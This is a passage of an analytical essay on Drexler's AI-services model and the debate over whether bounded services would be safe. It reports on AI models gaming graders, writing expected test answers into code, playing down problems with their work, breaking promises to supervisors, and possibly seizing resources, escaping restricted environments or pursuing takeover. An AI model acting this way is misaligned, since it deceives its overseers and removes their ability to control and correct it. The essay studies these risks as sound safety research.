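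In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler went further, writing that "compound, multi-component AI systems have become dominant". His support for this is weak. He cites a Berkeley article from February 2024, and the industry figures in his June 2025 essay came from an AI-written summary that he had not checked and told readers not to cite as facts. The claim also depends on what counts as a compound system. His best example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Drexler sees this as many components, but Ngo could point to one general model that does the understanding and uses everything else as tools.

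### One agent against a team

Researchers have tested whether dividing work among several AI agents improves the results. The largest such test, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, each with the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

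Two other results from Kim and colleagues favour integration. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task, adding agents tended to make results worse, so teams have less to contribute as models improve. Errors also grew 17.2-fold on the way to the final output when agents worked independently, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work first. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise found that efficiency does not rise steadily with the number of agents, and that structured coordination helps.

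There is a mathematical reason, close to Ngo's point about the essay, to expect a single agent to do better. Anything one agent tells another is derived from what the first agent knows, so the message can't contain more information about the right answer than the first agent had. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require several linked facts and giving single agents and teams the same budget of "thinking" text. The single agent was the best or statistically level with the best at every budget except the smallest, where neither could reason usefully. With 500 tokens (fragments of text) to think with, one DeepSeek model answered 38.3% of the harder questions alone and 33.2% as a chain of agents.

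The proof assumes that an agent makes perfect use of all the information it has, but real models get worse as the text they are working with grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this decline against the information lost when one agent hands work to another. In their illustrative example, an agent reconciles a ledger, and its chance of error rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 19% on the hundredth. One agent would finish 20 transactions without a mistake 57% of the time, while a relay of agents that each handle five would do so 71% of the time. Over 100 transactions, the single agent would almost never succeed, and the relay would succeed 16% of the time.

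For a real test of one model on a ledger task, Anchan and Sen predicted that the relay would start to do better at 10 steps. It did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tried. Dividing long jobs therefore helps even when the work is not specialised. Better memory would increase the number of steps needed before the relay does better, so this advantage could shrink.

Anchan and Sen also describe a result by Jwalapuram and colleagues that counts against Ngo's view. Six systems that designed their own teams almost always did worse than the much cheaper method of asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. But when a human expert divided up one text-heavy task, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. Ngo had expected parts that people specify to be uncompetitive, but here they did far better than the parts machines chose. However, this result comes from only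 one task, and Ngo had in mind structure that a network learns in training, which these systems did not have.

None of these experiments compares general models with specialised ones, since the teams are also made up of general language models. The results support dividing some work, as Drexler recommends, but they don't show that his 10,000 specialists would beat one large model.

### General models and robots

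Robotics offers a more direct comparison, because developers still train models specifically for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models control a simulated humanoid. Each model practises ten household and industrial tasks five times each, keeps only its notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes per task.

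Google DeepMind's dedicated model, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, turns images and instructions into movements. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot using it sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This pilot and the simulated test are too different to be used to compare dedicated models with general ones. The pilot covered one real task, and Google did not disclose the number of trials. The simulation covers ten varied tasks after brief practice.

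General models can already beat specialised code. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a test by the data company Toloka, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time at a difficult object-selection task with a two-armed robot, against 30% for conventional control software. Astra cost about $5 an attempt, which is a good reason to train a smaller model for a factory. When Astra could only choose from a list of movements that engineers had defined, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier version of the task, as Shah and Ngo would have predicted.

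The most capable systems still combine general and specialized models. In Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, general models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The Mercedes-Benz robot also ran on two models, one to keep track of the work and one to move the arms and hands.

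## Whether services would be safe and leave time to prepare

If services come first, people could use them to prepare for AGI agents. This would help only if the services are reasonably safe and arrive well before the agents.

### The case for bounded tasks

Drexler's argument for safety starts from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. A system benefits from surviving or collecting resources only if its goal leaves it time to use them. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine with the single goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. A translation system has no use for extra machinery, because its goal is met once it has translated its sentence. Drexler also argues from the orthogonality thesis that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a superintelligent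 system can have the goal of translating one sentence.

Minsky's example also shows that a task is bounded only if its time and resources are limited. A game of chess is over in a few hours, but asking for "the best possible game" sets no limit on the preparation.

Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation makes a service safer, although many people fear the opposite. His argument applies when developers score the system on a bounded task and deduct something for computation and side effects. Under those conditions, he writes, the optimised parts "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." Suppose a translator gets up to 100 points for quality and loses one point for each unit of computation. A version that uses five units predicting who might switch it off scores five points less than an otherwise identical version that doesn't, so training will tend to remove that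 computation, and harder training will remove it more thoroughly.

But if those five units of thought improved the translation by six points, training would preserve them. The argument therefore works only if instrumental goals don't help with the task.

### Whether a service would seize resources

Ngo put this to Shah as a dilemma. Suppose a service finds that it could do its task better by seizing many more resources. If it doesn't seize them, it isn't rationally pursuing its goal. If it does, it seems unsafe and is hardly using "bounded resources".

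Shah answered that the service would seize the resources, but he hoped it would have no way to seize a lot of them and put them to productive use before the task ended. He had in mind a limit on time, not on how well the service could perform.

This answer is good for a translator that finishes in two seconds but weaker for an agent that has three days to run experiments, because processors it took in the first hour would be useful for the other 71. Longer tasks are worth more to customers, so developers have a commercial reason to relax the time limit that keeps services safe.

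Donald Hobson, commenting on Shah's summary, objected that breaking out of a restricted environment is easy because it is full of holes nobody knows about. Shah replied with another reason for optimism. He said a system would need practice to get good at breaking out, and training would discourage that practice because the first clumsy attempts wouldn't help with the task. Hobson thought a really intelligent system could carry out a new plan successfully the first time. Shah's reply works best for systems whose work has nothing to do with computer security, since an agent that writes software all day is already practising many of the skills it would need to break out.

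### The cancer planner and the overseer

Dai considered a planning service that is asked for a plan to cure cancer, delivers one within its time limit, and stops. Dai asked why stopping on time would prevent the plan from causing human extinction, or from including steps to deceive anyone who might interfere. Whoever carried out the plan would do the damage, even if the planner had no goals after finishing.

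Shah admitted that he had overlooked this. He suggested that the instrumental goals would now be in the plan instead of the service, and that people could more easily see and correct them there. People could also ask for a plan that interprets the request sensibly rather than literally. He couldn't really say why this should be easier. Dai had also assumed that somebody in a hurry would remove the features that made the plans readable to humans, so nobody would be checking them.

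Drexler would split the cancer problem into the many jobs that make up medical research, such as developing techniques, modelling cells, running trials and choosing between proposals, and give them to different systems. The law already requires human oversight of the dangerous jobs. Other AI systems can predict which parts of a proposal people would object to, so that reviewers know where to look. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey estimated that checking the subtasks might delay a cure by hours or by months. He expected most people to accept that delay, but found the example "close enough to be unsettling". Drexler's method is probably safe if people follow it, but Dai points out that the services model doesn't force anyone to do so.

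Dividing work among services also requires an overseer to choose the services and combine their results. Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* identifies this overseer as the most likely place for an open-ended goal to return. Unlike a translator, which can plan only for the short term, an overseer has to follow complicated plans for as long as they take. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it.

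Companies might also choose to give an overseer an open-ended goal. Ngo argued that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It might then merge its services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats.

But he did not think competition would force companies into it. Missile defence and share trading need faster decisions than people can make, but strategy depends more on quality than on speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer an excellent list of options, and a person can pick one quickly. Shah compared this to following Google Maps while checking that the road isn't closed. Ngo replied that the person would have about as much control as a board of directors has over a chief executive.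 Shah thought that was still significant control, at least compared with what people would have over a superintelligence with long-term goals. But a board can usually understand what its chief executive is doing, and it might not understand a superhuman one.

### What training teaches besides the task

The argument so far assumes that training gives a system the goal its developers had in mind. Drexler discusses this assumption in a section on reinforcement learning, where he warns against treating a reward as something the trained system wants. A system can learn to do what earns rewards without having any concept of reward.

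It can also learn about the rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by using it. The table gives how often the copies broke the promise:

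| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also averaged results from 14 coding tests in which the grader and some other authority preferred different styles of code. As training went on, the models increasingly chose the grader's preferred style, while their preferences between the other authorities changed little. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and safety training might have reduced it. But the extra training was meant to make o3 more capable, not to make it please its grader.

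Drexler is right that strong optimisation constrains a system, but it constrains the system to do whatever raises its score, which isn't always the intended task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely write the expected test answers into their code, train on the questions used to test them, and play down problems with their work.

A system that wants a high score may still have a bounded goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current run of its task, so Shah's time limit would still apply. But the article also says that related motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A system might seek approval to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Højmark's measurement can't distinguish this system from one that wants approval for its own sake,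 and both would do well in the tests that Drexler expects developers to run before releasing a service.

The variety of tasks in training may matter too. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rounds of training, split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 rounds of reinforcement if there are ten kinds, but only about ten if there are 1,000. A strategy that works on everything, such as working out what the grader rewards, can get all 10,000 in both cases, if what the system learns on one task carries over to the others. In the model, even a strategy that is very rare at the start can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. Van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, likewise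 predict that more variety with a fixed amount of compute favours strategies that work across environments.

Training can also spread habits that don't increase the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest experiment, the reward depended on the quality of an action, and the trait was merely correlated with quality. The trait still became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Drexler's deduction for wasted effort would remove a habit of this kind that took a lot of effort, but one that took little could survive.

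These results support Drexler's advice more than his forecast. A system trained only to translate has little chance to learn a strategy that works on every task. But developers train general models on many kinds of tasks and then sell them as services, so the services could share a habit of pleasing the grader. This would also weaken Drexler's plan to have systems check one another's work, which depends on the systems being different enough not to make the same mistakes.

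### Unopposed preparation

Drexler's argument doesn't require every service to be safe forever if people can use the early ones to build defences. Section 32 of his report describes a period of "unopposed preparation", when people have superintelligent services and no dangerous agent is yet able to resist. People would use one set of services to invent attacks and another to design defences against them, in simulations that resolved every uncertainty in the attackers' favour. They would then install the defences, with far more resources than any attacker could collect, and watch for anyone building something dangerous.

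An agent that appeared later might be unable to take over, even if it were superintelligent and had terrible goals. Bostrom's "superpowers" require a system to be much better than the rest of the world at something like strategy or hacking. If the world already has superintelligent strategists and secure computers, the agent has no such advantage. Drexler points out that some practical operating systems already have mathematically proven security guarantees.

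Dai asked why there would be time to prepare if someone could assemble an agent from services almost immediately. Shah first defended Drexler by saying that nobody would need to build one, since services could do anything an agent could. Dai replied that many people would build one for the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready. Shah then guessed that Drexler would consider a hastily built agent too weak to do that, because it wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it.

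Dai reasonably replied that if agents are no stronger than services, ordinary police and armies equipped with services could deal with them, so Section 32 is unnecessary. Shah thought Drexler had written the section for people who, like Shah, expect agents to be stronger. But those are the people who most need a long gap between services and agents, and Drexler gives them little reason to expect one. Shah's intuition that agents would take longer rested partly on machine learning being bad at explicit reasoning, which is no longer a safe assumption.

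Preparation would probably also take longer than Drexler's sketch suggests. Services might design a worldwide defence in a week, but governments would still have to agree on who runs it and whom it is used to monitor. Drexler mostly sets these questions aside. Ngo thought it unwise to rely on global coordination, and said that if services proved fairly harmless, people would conclude that the warnings about AI had been wrong. Shah put the chance of getting both powerful services and good enough coordination at perhaps 5%, a number he called completely made up.

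McCluskey thought that much also depends on relatively responsible organisations developing comprehensive services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI, and he called this one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. A struggling start-up might gamble on an agent even if a company like Google were satisfied with services. Powerful AI might not remain restricted to large organisations, because Drexler's own estimates suggest that a single supercomputer-class machine could already exceed the basic capacity of the human brain. McCluskey was still about 50% confident that the services model and ordinary vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

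### Which services arrive first

Even a long gap between AI services and AGI agents would help little if the dangerous services arrived at the start of it and the protective ones at the end. Dai thought this was likely because many services that increase risk only have to solve technical problems, while many that reduce it need good general judgment.

Shah had suggested building a service to predict how disruptive a new technology would be. Dai asked how anyone would build it, since there are few past examples to learn from and new technologies create situations unlike the old ones. Dai added that a system with enough general reasoning ability for this could probably invent dangerous technologies too, and people would already have used it for that. Shah said he couldn't really explain how to build the service, and agreed that Dai's scenarios were a problem.

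OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that hacking partly fits Dai's prediction. But defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws in computers before attackers find them. Dai's claim is more convincing for services that have to predict how whole societies will react.

### What to work on

Drexler did not present services as harmless. In a section titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", he warns that they could:

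- help people build dangerous AGI agents
- give criminals and hostile governments new abilities
- disrupt jobs, businesses, privacy and military security, even when nobody intends harm
- supply addictive or misleading products that people welcome
- interact in ways that make a group of services behave like an agent

Drexler recommends using services to counter most of the risks that services create. Researchers could use services to study how to control an AGI agent before anyone builds one, and governments could use them for monitoring and defence. His proposed guidelines would start with things that good engineers already do, such as testing systems on particular tasks and building them from parts they understand.

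Dai thought the report paid too little attention to problems other than misuse and rebellion. Rapid change could put people in situations where their judgment is poor, even if everyone means well and every service works. Dai wanted researchers to ask how people and AI together could minimise total risk, instead of treating human choices as a separate problem.

Ngo argued that technical researchers should concentrate on agents with unlimited goals even if services come first. He reasoned that someone will eventually be able to build such agents, and that they are much more likely than services to cause a catastrophe. He also thought a large risk is easier to reduce by a given amount than a small one. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5.

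Shah accepted the arithmetic but not Ngo's conclusion. At the time, one person was working on the services model and tens or hundreds were working on agents, so the next researcher could reduce risk more by working on services. Cutting the 5% risk from services by a fifth would remove a full percentage point, while cutting the 50% risk from agents by a hundredth would remove half a point. Shah also thought that if services came first, it would be reasonable to make them safe and then use them to prevent or control agents, since a strong AI overseer would be far more useful in that world. This plan needs time between the arrival of services and agents, so the choice of research also depends on the gap that Dai doubted.

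Drexler's recent writing relies more on institutions and incentives than on a long head start. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* models the use of powerful AI on large organisations, where different groups propose plans, criticise them, choose between them and carry them out, so no single mind has to do everything. Drexler also argues that AI could create so much wealth that rivals would gain more from cooperating than from fighting over shares of it. That would make a joint defence easier to negotiate, but a government that expects its rival to build an agent first may still decide not to wait.
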